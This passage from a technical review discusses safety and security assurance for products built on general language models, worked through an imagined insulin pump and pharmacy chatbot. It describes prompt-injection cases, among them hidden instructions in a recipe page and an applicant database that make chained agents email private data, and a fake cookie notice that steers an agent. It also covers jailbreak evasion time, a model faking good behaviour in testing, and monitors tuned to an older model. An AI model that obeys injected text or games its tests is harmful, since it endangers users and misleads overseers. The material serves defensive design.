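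Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent because, they argue, the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements. The pump's model, for example, also talks to the patient. It might tell the patient that a low reading is probably a faulty sensor, or that the pump can stay off overnight. The patient may act on either answer, so both count as dangerous commands under the method, even though neither reaches the pump. Nobody can list all such answers. An analyst could write "the answer misleads the patient about treatment", but that names the problem without specifying which answers are misleading.

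STPA-Sec therefore works for the channel between the model and the pump, but only partly for the conversation. *SAMD* (2026) describes a tool that helps analysts apply the method to medical devices with machine learning by looking for ways false data could lead to harm. The tool would suit the pump's blood sugar readings much better than the conversation.

### What a wargame found

Analysts can identify a system's dangerous commands without knowing how it could be attacked. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested this in an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base, with an AI agent that let one person supervise all of them. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team without full knowledge of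 the system used a modified version of the method to plan attacks.

Both teams identified the same four kinds of loss but ranked them differently. They also identified most of the same hazards, though the blue team missed the hazard that a drone could become uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues say the agreement on hazards makes sense because hazards don't depend on how the system is built.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant, and the blue team had failed to anticipate 11. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded. One successful attack created a distraction far from the real intruders, exploiting the drones' tendency to investigate anything ambiguous. An attempt to disguise the intruders as friendly troops failed because the blue team had given its own people machine-readable tags.

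This was a single exercise, and some verdicts were provisional. For one attack, which used printed patterns to hide people from the drones' cameras, the recorded outcome was that it needed testing in practice. Even so, the result supports using the method to identify harm, but not relying on it to predict attackers. The pump team should assume that attackers will find routes to a dangerous proposal that are missing from its analysis.

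The method can also expose safeguards that act too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to analyse how an AI company might use a coding agent on its own software. One dangerous command was a shutdown order that arrived after the damage was done. Slow internal procedures or a warning stuck in a queue could cause the delay. The pump's provider might likewise review conversations only after they end, which helps find abuse but can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered.

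Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that the published rules named somebody who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could restrict it. The pump's maker should decide in advance who can switch off the model's dose proposals at night or on a holiday. The researchers had no operational data to confirm their scenarios, and they say other analysts might reach different results from the same documents. They also used a language model to generate some of the candidate scenarios.

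### Lists that nobody can finish

FMVEA's list of failures and vulnerabilities still works for the pump's motor, its radio, and its connection to the model. For the model itself, the analysts would have to list the ways something that accepts almost any text can go wrong.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample row of such an analysis. The component is the mechanism that aligns a model with its developer's intentions, the failure is that the model becomes deceptive, and the cause is training that rewards answers that trick human reviewers. An extended version rates the failure's occurrence as "low but non-zero". The row has the correct form, but an engineer could do little with it because it gives neither an input that triggers the failure nor a usable rate.

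The version in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is more practical. It connects failures to their causes, observable signals and controls, and covers data, tools, people and adversarial conditions as well as the model. One of its examples is a change in the documents a model consults, which can directly affect the model's answers. This example could prompt the pump's maker to ask who checks updates to the app's food database. But entries such as hallucination or brittleness are types of failure, and a tester who knows the type still doesn't know which question will produce a lethal answer.

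Carlucci and colleagues rejected ordinary failure mode analysis for their study because it is less suited to dangers from interactions between parts. They also rejected the guide-word method that the reactor's safety team had used earlier, partly because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary.

The lower levels of an attack tree are hard to complete for a general model. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds attack trees for a healthcare system based on a language model, one for each of three attacker goals. The goal most relevant to the pump is "intervening in medical procedures". Each tree separates the conditions an attacker needs from the attack itself and shows where a defence would make the attack harder. The pump's tree could start in the same way: hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to propose a wrong dose, and the patient has to accept it. But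 the team would then have to add a branch under "the model proposes a wrong dose" for every wording that makes the model do so.

A more durable approach is to list what needs protection separately from the attacks, as *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) recommends for assistants in cars. For the pump, the list of what needs protection would hardly change from year to year.

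### When should the teams meet?

If the pump's maker ties its synchronisation points to project phases, such as the end of design, the safety and security specialists may not meet again until the next version of the pump. Meanwhile, somebody may publish a new jailbreak every week, and the provider may replace the model. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

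Carlucci and colleagues describe how, when a company changes models, the new model can behave differently from the first day while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. On the pump, a filter trained to spot the old model's dangerous proposals might miss the new model's. Small differences between versions can matter too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses language models for hazard analysis and found hazards that included results attributed to different model versions, rules that changed between runs, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis.

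The obvious remedy is to hold the meetings in response to events. Breier and Hou reopen a decision about car hardware when the design or the likely attackers change, when a new secret or security decision needs protection, or when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components. The pump's team could also meet when the model changes or when what it can read changes.

Even then, the team couldn't hold a full review for every new jailbreak. The table of dangerous proposals would help it decide which jailbreaks matter. A new jailbreak changes little if the design already assumes that the model may propose anything, but the team has to quickly retest any of the maker's safety claims that depend on the model refusing.

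### Which steps survive

The pump's maker could keep some part of every method, though seldom all of it:

| Method | What still works | What fails or soon goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Attack feasibility rating | Comparing attacks that need tools or physical access | Ranking jailbreaks |
| SAHARA | Sending life-threatening threats to the safety engineers | Scoring jailbreaks by the skill they require |
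| FMVEA | Rows for the motor, the radio and the link to the model | A complete set of rows for the model |
| STPA-Sec | Dangerous dose proposals and the limits derived from them | A complete list of misleading answers or of attacks |
| Attack-fault trees | The upper branches, down to a wrong proposal | The branches below it, and probabilities that assume independence |
| Security-informed safety case | Asking how an attacker could undermine each claim | Claims that the model will always refuse |
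| Safety-Security Assurance Framework | Links from a vulnerability to the claims it affects | Meetings fixed by project phase |

The steps that still work mostly describe harm to the patient and commands to the pump, which don't change when the provider updates the model. The other steps fail because they require predicting what the model will do or what attackers will think of.

A team that keeps only the co-assurance steps that still apply to a general model has to assume the model could produce any output, and has to measure separately how well it works for ordinary patients.

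### The security engineers' reply

A security engineer could object that this makes an old problem sound new. A web browser opens pages written by anyone, and nobody tries to list them all. Security engineers group weaknesses into families and limit what an attacker can reach through any one program. Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, has made a similar checklist for language models, called PHANTOM-B. He compares new attacks to new songs, which appear constantly, and advises analysts to learn the genres instead of trying to know every song.

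Carmakers continue threat analysis after production begins. ISO/SAE 21434 requires continual activities that supply information for ongoing risk assessments, and vulnerability management until security support for the vehicle ends. It defines triage as deciding whether new security information is relevant to a product. UN Regulation No. 155, which manufacturers must meet to get a vehicle approved in markets such as the EU and Japan, also requires them to manage security risks after production. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* describes a tool that can speed up the work by scoring attacks automatically.

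Most of this reply is right, so developers can't claim that a model's input is too varied to analyse. The car industry already calls for something much like event-triggered meetings. But a browser's developers can state exactly what a page must never do, such as read the user's private files. The pump's developers can do this for dose commands but not for medical advice, because an answer that harms one patient may be correct for another. A browser's developers can also often fix a flaw permanently, whereas retraining a model makes a bad answer less likely without ruling it out.

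The other difference is how fast attacks and repairs can spread. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, call vehicle security an uneven contest, because the maker has limited time before production while attackers have the car's whole working life. The repair for the Jeep radio took about eighteen months to reach cars already on the road. A jailbreak can spread in an afternoon, but the provider of a hosted model can also fix the model for every pump at once.

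The pump's maker can't make that repair itself, and the car standard would not oblige the provider to make it. ISO/SAE exclude systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, though a manufacturer may choose to consider them. A carmaker whose assistant runs in someone else's data centre would therefore have to rely on its contract. The pump's maker would need a contract that requires the provider to announce model changes in advance and report any jailbreak that can affect a dose.

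## Can the system around the model restore the separation?

The maker of the insulin pump can't repair the provider's model, but it controls the parts between the model and the patient. If one of those parts can stop an excessive dose by itself, the maker no longer has to predict what users will persuade the model to propose. Safety engineers can analyse that part for faults, and security engineers can protect it from attackers.

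### Three uses of AI in a safety system

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. On the pump, they might look like this:

| Use | Pump example | What hostile text could affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A model decides when to cut off the insulin | The safety function itself |
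| A conventional safety function for equipment that AI controls | A model proposes doses and a simple program limits them | The proposals, but not the limit |
| AI as a tool for designing safety functions | A model drafts the limiting program | The draft, which engineers can check before the pump goes on sale |

The first use is the hardest to justify. ISO/IEC point out that a machine-learning function's behaviour is hard to explain and its performance is hard to guarantee. A general model also has users who want it to fail. The second use suits the pump better because the safety claim doesn't depend on the model. A separate function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, and TR 5469 has a section on this kind of supervision.

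### The dose limiter

Suppose every dose has to pass through a small separate processor inside the pump. This limiter records how much insulin the motor has delivered and allows at most 10 units in any four hours. (The figures are illustrative, and a doctor would set a real limit for each patient.) If a user persuades the model to propose 50 units, the patient gets no more than 10.

Engineers could estimate how often pressure in the reactor would get too high. They can't estimate how often a hostile user will make the model propose an excessive dose, but they can assume the worst, that somebody is always trying. An overdose then begins as soon as the limiter fails dangerously, so overdoses can begin no more often than the limiter fails this way. If it does so once in 10 million hours, each pump has such a failure about once in 1,100 years, however often anyone jailbreaks the model. IEC 61508's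 scale of dangerous failures per hour is meant for functions like the limiter's.

This reasoning works for random hardware failures, which no wording can cause, but not for design mistakes. Suppose the limiter's count restarts at midnight. A user who notices this can get 10 units just before midnight and another 10 just after. The limiter therefore has to be simple enough for engineers to find such mistakes. If the pump accepts doses from 0 to 25 units in steps of 0.05, there are 501 possible proposals. The amount delivered in the previous four hours can take 201 values, from 0 to 10 units. Engineers can test all 100,701 combinations, which would be impossible for a model that accepts free text, and then check the clock and the record of past doses separately.

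Security engineers have to make sure that attackers can't change the limit, the clock or the record. The phone app, including the model, should have no access to them. The maker could require a doctor to connect a device to the pump to change the limit, and could have the pump reject any software without the maker's digital signature. Attack feasibility ratings are more useful here than for jailbreaks, because these attacks require equipment and access to the pump. Without such protection, attackers could compromise the limiter, as they did the safety controllers in the Triton attack.

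The limit still allows a meal-sized dose when the patient hasn't eaten. The maker could set a lower limit between meals, but the limiter would then need to know when the patient is eating. If it got this information from the model, a user could persuade the model to falsely report a meal. A button on the pump would be safer. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, with several simple guards for different driving conditions and a thoroughly verified detector that selects the right one.

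The limiter also can't help if the model proposes too little insulin. In that case, the pump could return to a schedule set by the doctor.

### Guards, diversity and defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case for designs like this. To deal with unreliable AI, they prefer to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that check what it does. The alternative is to improve the AI until people can trust it, and they accept that many systems need both approaches.

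A guard needs reliable information about the world. In one of their examples, AI flies an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a set area. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and conventional guidance can take over if it strays. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Ordinary software can calculate whether a manoeuvre is safe if it knows where everything is, but finding a pedestrian usually takes AI. If the guard relies on the car's own detections, it can't protect a pedestrian the car has missed.

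A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this problem, but it reacts crudely. It might brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could have driven over. Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it simplistic to argue that two different AI systems would rarely fail together because their failures are independent, since some situations are hard for every system and no feasible test could establish independence. They use diversity for a more modest purpose, which they illustrate with nuclear power plants. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions start to leave the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer.

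On the pump, a second model could review each proposal before it reached the limiter. This would catch many mistakes that the limiter would allow. But as with two filters, a hostile user can look for requests that get past both models, so the maker shouldn't rely on the second one in the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby deliberately treat safety and security together, though most of their examples are accidents. Their argument for a simple final guard still applies under attack if the guard is well protected, but the benefit of the AI layers before it is much less certain.

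They also doubt that better models will make guards unnecessary, and borrow an example from Koopman, who writes about self-driving car safety. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first will have seen essentially all its faults, but the developers of the second will have seen only about 1%. In a general model, hostile users could find the other 99,000.

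### Keeping web pages from choosing an agent's actions

The limiter checks the final action, while other designs intervene earlier by controlling which text can influence an agent's choice of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of these designs. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

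CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the strictest. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work. If a patient asked the pump's app to read a recipe and propose a dose, it would go roughly like this:

1. A "privileged" model sees the patient's request but not the recipe. It writes a short program that fetches the page, finds the amount of carbohydrate, calculates a dose and proposes it.
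2. A "quarantined" model reads the page and returns the amount of carbohydrate. It can't use any tools.
3. Conventional software runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from the page and checks them against security policies before each action.

Suppose the page contains a hidden instruction to email the patient's readings to a stranger. The privileged model never receives it, and the program has no step that sends email, so the readings aren't sent. CaMeL thus separates instructions from data outside the model, where conventional software can enforce a boundary that Zhou and colleagues found no way to enforce inside a model.

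The page can still supply false data. It might list 200 grams of carbohydrate for the recipe when the true figure is 40. At one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the program would propose 20 units instead of 4. A policy could require the patient to approve any dose based on a web page, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The dose limiter would at least cap the dose at 10 units.

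CaMeL also trusts the person who makes the request. A patient who asks for a dangerous dose, or pastes in a jailbreak from a forum, instructs the privileged model directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their patterns do not block this route. These designs therefore protect against hostile third-party content much better than against an adversarial user.

### What the protection costs

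In published tests, CaMeL stops nearly all hidden instructions, but researchers disagree about how much it reduces usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance on ordinary tasks as comparable with and without CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Some of the disagreement may also come from which model writes the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried an extension of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss of usefulness tended to be smaller with more capable models.

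More capable models may not remove a second cost. CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, so it struggles when the content determines what to do next, as in "do whatever the clinic's letter says". *Kairos* (2026), which describes another rival, left CaMeL out of a test of open-ended tasks for this reason. Kairos itself gave these results on that test:

| | No protection | Kairos |
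|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Tasks completed while under attack | 55.5% | 37.1% |

Kairos thus interferes little with normal use, but an attacker who can't take over the agent may still stop it from finishing its work. Other defences do worse on the same tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the test, found that every defence tried with GPT-4o made the agent much less useful.

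*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that another model rewrote after seeing which earlier versions had worked. One filter had blocked every attack on a fixed list, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it. Some designs that restrict an agent's actions resisted the attacks better. Attacks succeeded most often when the user named no action and left the choice to the text the agent read, which is also the kind of request that CaMeL handles worst.

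An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen faces a similar difficulty, because what will appear can't be known in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a plan with many branches before the agent saw anything. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in a simpler test. The protected agent kept 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance with five attempts at each task, but only 28% with one. A hostile page couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could steer the agent down the wrong branch. One advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, which the agent clicked because its plan included dealing with cookie notices.

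The separation can also fail when one protected agent passes a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents that each used CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as trusted, as it would any user's request, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague. Ladkin's example of the repeater has the same weakness, since each side assumes that somebody else has made the messages trustworthy.

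Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's security policies, one of which might have blocked the email. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a broader test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

The conventional software in these designs also needs verification. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. A dose limiter that compares two numbers is much easier to verify.

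### Official advice for industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies similar ideas to the computers that control physical equipment at sites such as power stations and waterworks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

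Their reason is that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. This would be true even if nobody attacked the plant. They list prompt injection separately, among the security risks that can lead to wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures.

The agencies accept AI in plants. They expect small predictive models to run close to the machinery and language models to run mostly in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. They prefer the plant to send data out without giving the AI lasting access to its systems, much like the one-way gateways the FBI recommended after Triton. If AI takes part in control, they want a person involved, limits on safe operation, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also want the plant's functional safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail.

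At the chemical plant, a language model could read exported pressure records and suggest inspecting a valve. The shutdown function would still work if the suggestion were wrong, but bad advice could affect the plant if an employee acted on it. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, and warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

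The guidance imposes no requirements, and it doesn't cover AI that generates harmful content. It is therefore of little use to the pharmacy, whose assistant controls no equipment.

### When the text itself does the harm

The dose limiter works because insulin has to pass through the pump, where software can count it. The pump's model can also hurt the patient by producing a message that a low glucose reading is probably a sensor fault. If the patient reads the message and decides not to eat, the limiter can't prevent the harm because it only blocks insulin doses.

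A reactor is safe when its feed valves are closed, but a language model that answers patients' questions has no simple safe state that suits them all. The nearest equivalent is to refuse to answer, which could make things worse for a patient whose blood sugar is falling and who needs to know what to do. A fixed message with an emergency number would help some patients, but others would get no answer to an ordinary question.

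A simple guard is also hard to build. Suppose the pharmacy blocks any reply that mentions more than four tablets. The guard would allow "take two every three hours", which adds up to far more than four a day, but block the warning "never take eight tablets". To tell these replies apart, the guard has to interpret language. In practice, that means using another model, which a user can also try to manipulate.

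The guard may also lack the information it needs. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a user asks a model to rewrite a text, and the guard can't tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising somebody else's. They conclude that guards for general-purpose AI can offer only weak assurance. They would still put such guards outside the model, because a guard inside it is likely to share its mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly argue that filters force attackers to deceive two systems instead of one but can't guarantee to stop them. Deceiving both can take considerable work, as shown by the hours experts spent trying to get past the best weapons classifiers.

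Designers can regain some control by restricting what the model may produce. If it writes a computer program or a schedule, a conventional tool can often check the result, however the model arrived at it. Medical advice has no such checker, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design for a chatbot much like the pharmacy's. The model only finds the relevant passages in the medicine's leaflet, and the software displays them word for word. The reseller could never get it to recommend eight tablets, because the leaflet contains no such sentence. A user might still persuade the model to leave out a warning, though, and the chatbot couldn't explain difficult passages to honest customers.

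The pharmacy could also limit how many packets it sells to each customer. Like the dose limiter, this would work whatever the assistant recommended, although a customer could go to another shop. The provider of a general model has no comparable control over instructions for making a weapon. Once the user has read them, someone else controls any remaining barrier, such as a restriction on buying the ingredients.

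## Can one assurance case cover accident, misuse and attack?

An assurance case for the reactor's shutdown function might claim that the function fails less than once in 200 demands. The evidence would include failure data for the valves, test reports and a review of the program. If the owner keeps testing the valves and changes nothing, the claim should still hold next year, because valves, unlike attackers, don't find new ways to defeat the shutdown function.

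A claim that people can't get dangerous help from a general model goes out of date faster, because they can read about the safeguards, try again after each refusal and tell each other what worked. The developer therefore has to estimate how hard they would need to try, and keep checking whether that has changed.

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to help with serious harm. Adaptive users threaten this argument less, since no wording can extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. Once a model has the skill, the developer needs a control case, which depends on safeguards.

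### An argument based on effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause some unspecified large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or money lost per year.

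Three claims support this one. The assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices along one particular route. The risk from that route stays below the threshold as long as the developer maintains the safeguards and follows its own policies. And the developer will maintain them. Most of the work goes into the second claim:

1. Specialists write a set of requests that a novice would need answered.
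2. Testers try to get answers from the guarded assistant. The developer records the time they take and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded assistant's answer).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, so that bans don't interrupt the main test.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much time people need to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.
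5. An "uplift model" converts that time into expected harm.
6. After release the testing continues, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the threshold.

The uplift model treats safeguards as a delay. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Then

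expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer works out the expected harm with the guarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

To find p(t) for the guarded assistant, the developer starts with the unguarded one. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards, the same progress also takes the evasion time E(r), so

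p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, regards this connection between test results and estimated harm as the key contribution.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 25 people a year attempt the harm, each success causes €100 million of damage, and the developer tolerates an uplift of €15 million a year. Each person would make two requests a day to an unguarded assistant. Testers needed a day to evade the safeguards for each request, so two requests take two extra days, and a day's progress now takes three days. Someone who works for 270 days therefore makes the progress they would have made in 90 days without the safeguards.

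| Time spent on the attempt | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded assistant | Success, guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 270 days | 10% | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Expected damage per year | | €10 million | €90 million | €20 million |

The guarded figure for 30 days is zero because 30 guarded days are equivalent to only 10 unguarded ones, and in the uplift model nobody succeeds in under two weeks.

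The safeguards cut the uplift from €80 million to €10 million, which is below the threshold. They work because most people run out of time or patience before they succeed, though every request remains possible.

### Do the testers represent real attackers?

Clymer and colleagues want testers who are, on average, more competent than individual novices and have at least the same resources. The developer hires contractors for their skill, pays them for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. It also avoids testers who own shares in the company, since they might not want to delay a release.

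These precautions are sensible, but the result is sensitive to any remaining error. If real users in the example needed half a day per request instead of a day, their work would take twice as long as with an unguarded assistant, not three times. Linear interpolation between the values in the table would then give an uplift of about €25 million, well above the threshold.

The average user's skill also matters less once people share jailbreaks, because a novice can then use one found by the most skilled outsider. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real user could. This should catch jailbreaks that are for sale, but it can miss one that a small group keeps secret. In Anthropic's tests, described earlier, outside experts found an attack that every bounty participant had missed.

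The list of requests may be unrepresentative too, especially if there are many routes to the harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy or close to harmless work. If users can't jailbreak the assistant into helping with that task, they probably can't for the others, though the developer would have to justify that inference with data or expert judgement.

### How good is the estimate of harm?

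Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success without AI. For a rare catastrophe they may have few past cases to learn from, and modest errors in their estimates can reverse the conclusion. The uplift model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a capable assistant might encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. In the example, ten extra attempts a year would raise the uplift from €10 million to €18 million.

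Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its six assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them conservative. But a developer that is too conservative everywhere may keep raising false alarms.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should study human users to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm people could do with a frontier model than with conventional tools. Such studies could replace some guesses about how likely an attempt is to succeed, but they couldn't show how many people will try or how much damage a success would cause.

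### How quickly does the developer respond to a leak?

If somebody published a universal jailbreak that made evasion almost effortless, the uplift in the example would rise towards €80 million a year. The rise would take time, because a novice would still need weeks or months to finish the work.

Clymer and colleagues simulated such a leak with example values, and the risk took three months to pass the threshold. They conclude that a response within one month is fast enough. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, and the three-month result depends on their example values. If a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days, a month would be too slow. They leave such cases open.

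One version of their claim also counts the month from when the developer identifies the risk, so a leak that goes unnoticed for ten weeks could pass the three-month mark before the repair is due.

The assumption that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of requests a day looks like the weakest one against adaptive users. Someone who expects the jailbreak to stop working soon has good reason to ask every question that afternoon and save the answers. A repair the next morning would protect against later users but would come too late to stop this one.

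### Accident and theft inside the misuse case

The case also depends on claims about accident and attack. The developer has to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, which means ruling out, for example, that the model is faking good behaviour during testing. Clymer and colleagues address this with short arguments about what current models can do and which goals they might plausibly have.

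The developer must also show that nobody will remove the safeguards. Apart from the developer's own policies, the only evidence is that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable" of doing so. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the classifiers, identity checks or bans. The safety argument therefore relies on protection that other people are supposed to provide, much like the security environment in IEC TR 63069. A single line is enough for a worked example, but a real developer would need a full security argument that also covers insiders.

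The case mostly doesn't cover accidents that happen to honest users. A mistaken dose from the pharmacy's assistant wouldn't affect a claim about large-scale misuse, so the developer would need a separate argument to cover such accidents.

### Broader assurance cases

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in joining the claims. The framework, written for the US Defense Department, has one main claim: at every stage of its life, the system does what it is meant to do and creates no unacceptable risks. Evidence on safety, security, law and performance all supports that claim, which applies only while people use the system in the way its developers have defined.

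Kapusta and colleagues explain why separate reviews can fail. A security team might test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses but never try misleading sensor data. A safety board might confirm that the mechanical parts are reliable without realising that misleading data could make the robot move dangerously. The robot would pass both reviews despite this danger. Kapusta and colleagues therefore treat adversaries as one more external cause of risk, to be assessed together with the others.

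This approach joins safety and security at the right place, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. It defines risk by severity and probability, and nobody can estimate the probability of an attack from failure data. Also, because the claim applies only "within its defined scope", a team could write the scope to exclude hostile input and then support the claim without testing any.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates instead. They explain that a traditional safety case depends on a stable design and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. The owner of a system may also, like the insulin pump's maker, depend on a model that another company updates without notice. They want evaluation results to update the case continuously.

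Their templates sort claims by form, such as claims that a system lacks a capability or stays within a constraint. Claims about accidents and attacks can both fit these forms, but the sorting doesn't show how one affects the other. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. One argument they describe for such systems compares them with the existing process. A comparison on past tenders would reveal little about how the system would respond to a bidder who hides an instruction in a future tender.

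| Proposal | What the main claim covers | How accident and attack are connected |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Harm added by misuse | Model misbehaviour and removal of the safeguards enter as supporting claims |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Intended outcomes and all unacceptable risks | One risk assessment treats adversaries as a further cause |
| Lee and colleagues | Whatever the developer needs to show | The same templates can hold both |
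| Johnson's Safety-Security Assurance Framework | Safety and security in separate arguments | Explicit links between the arguments |

A single case can work for a system like the insulin pump. To support the claim that the pump never exceeds the doctor's dose limit, the case needs evidence that the limiter works and that attackers can't change it. It doesn't need evidence about why the model proposed too high a dose. This is the advantage of the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

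The model's advice to the patient has no such guard. The maker could still put everything under one claim about harm, supported by a failure rate for honest patients and a record of the hours experts spent attacking the model. But it couldn't combine the two into one figure, and it would have to renew them at different times.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. An assurance case could form part of that documentation, though the Act doesn't require one by name. An amendment dated 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)) is now in force.

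The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If the pump's model counts as high-risk because it is part of such a product, its maker has until August 2028 to comply. The amendment also moved machinery to a sector-specific approach to avoid overlapping laws, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

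The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to run one risk management process throughout the system's life. The process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must consider how measures taken to meet different requirements interact, which would include a security code delaying the pump's stop command. The provider must also judge the overall remaining risk acceptable, and that judgement would make a natural main claim for an assurance case.

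Whether this process covers adversarial users depends on what counts as misuse. The Act's definition, reproduced in springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, includes use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Jailbreaks are foreseeable, and the definition doesn't exclude deliberate acts, whereas the car industry excludes them through its definition of feature abuse. aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, treats Article 9 as covering malicious actors.

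*Recital 65*, which explains the law without adding duties, weakens this a little. It states that providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. Training a general model to refuse is one of the main safeguards.

Testing under Article 9 must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider set in advance. A probabilistic threshold suits honest patients, but for hostile ones the provider could add a metric such as hours of expert effort, since the article allows any metric appropriate to the system's purpose.

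### Where Article 15 divides them

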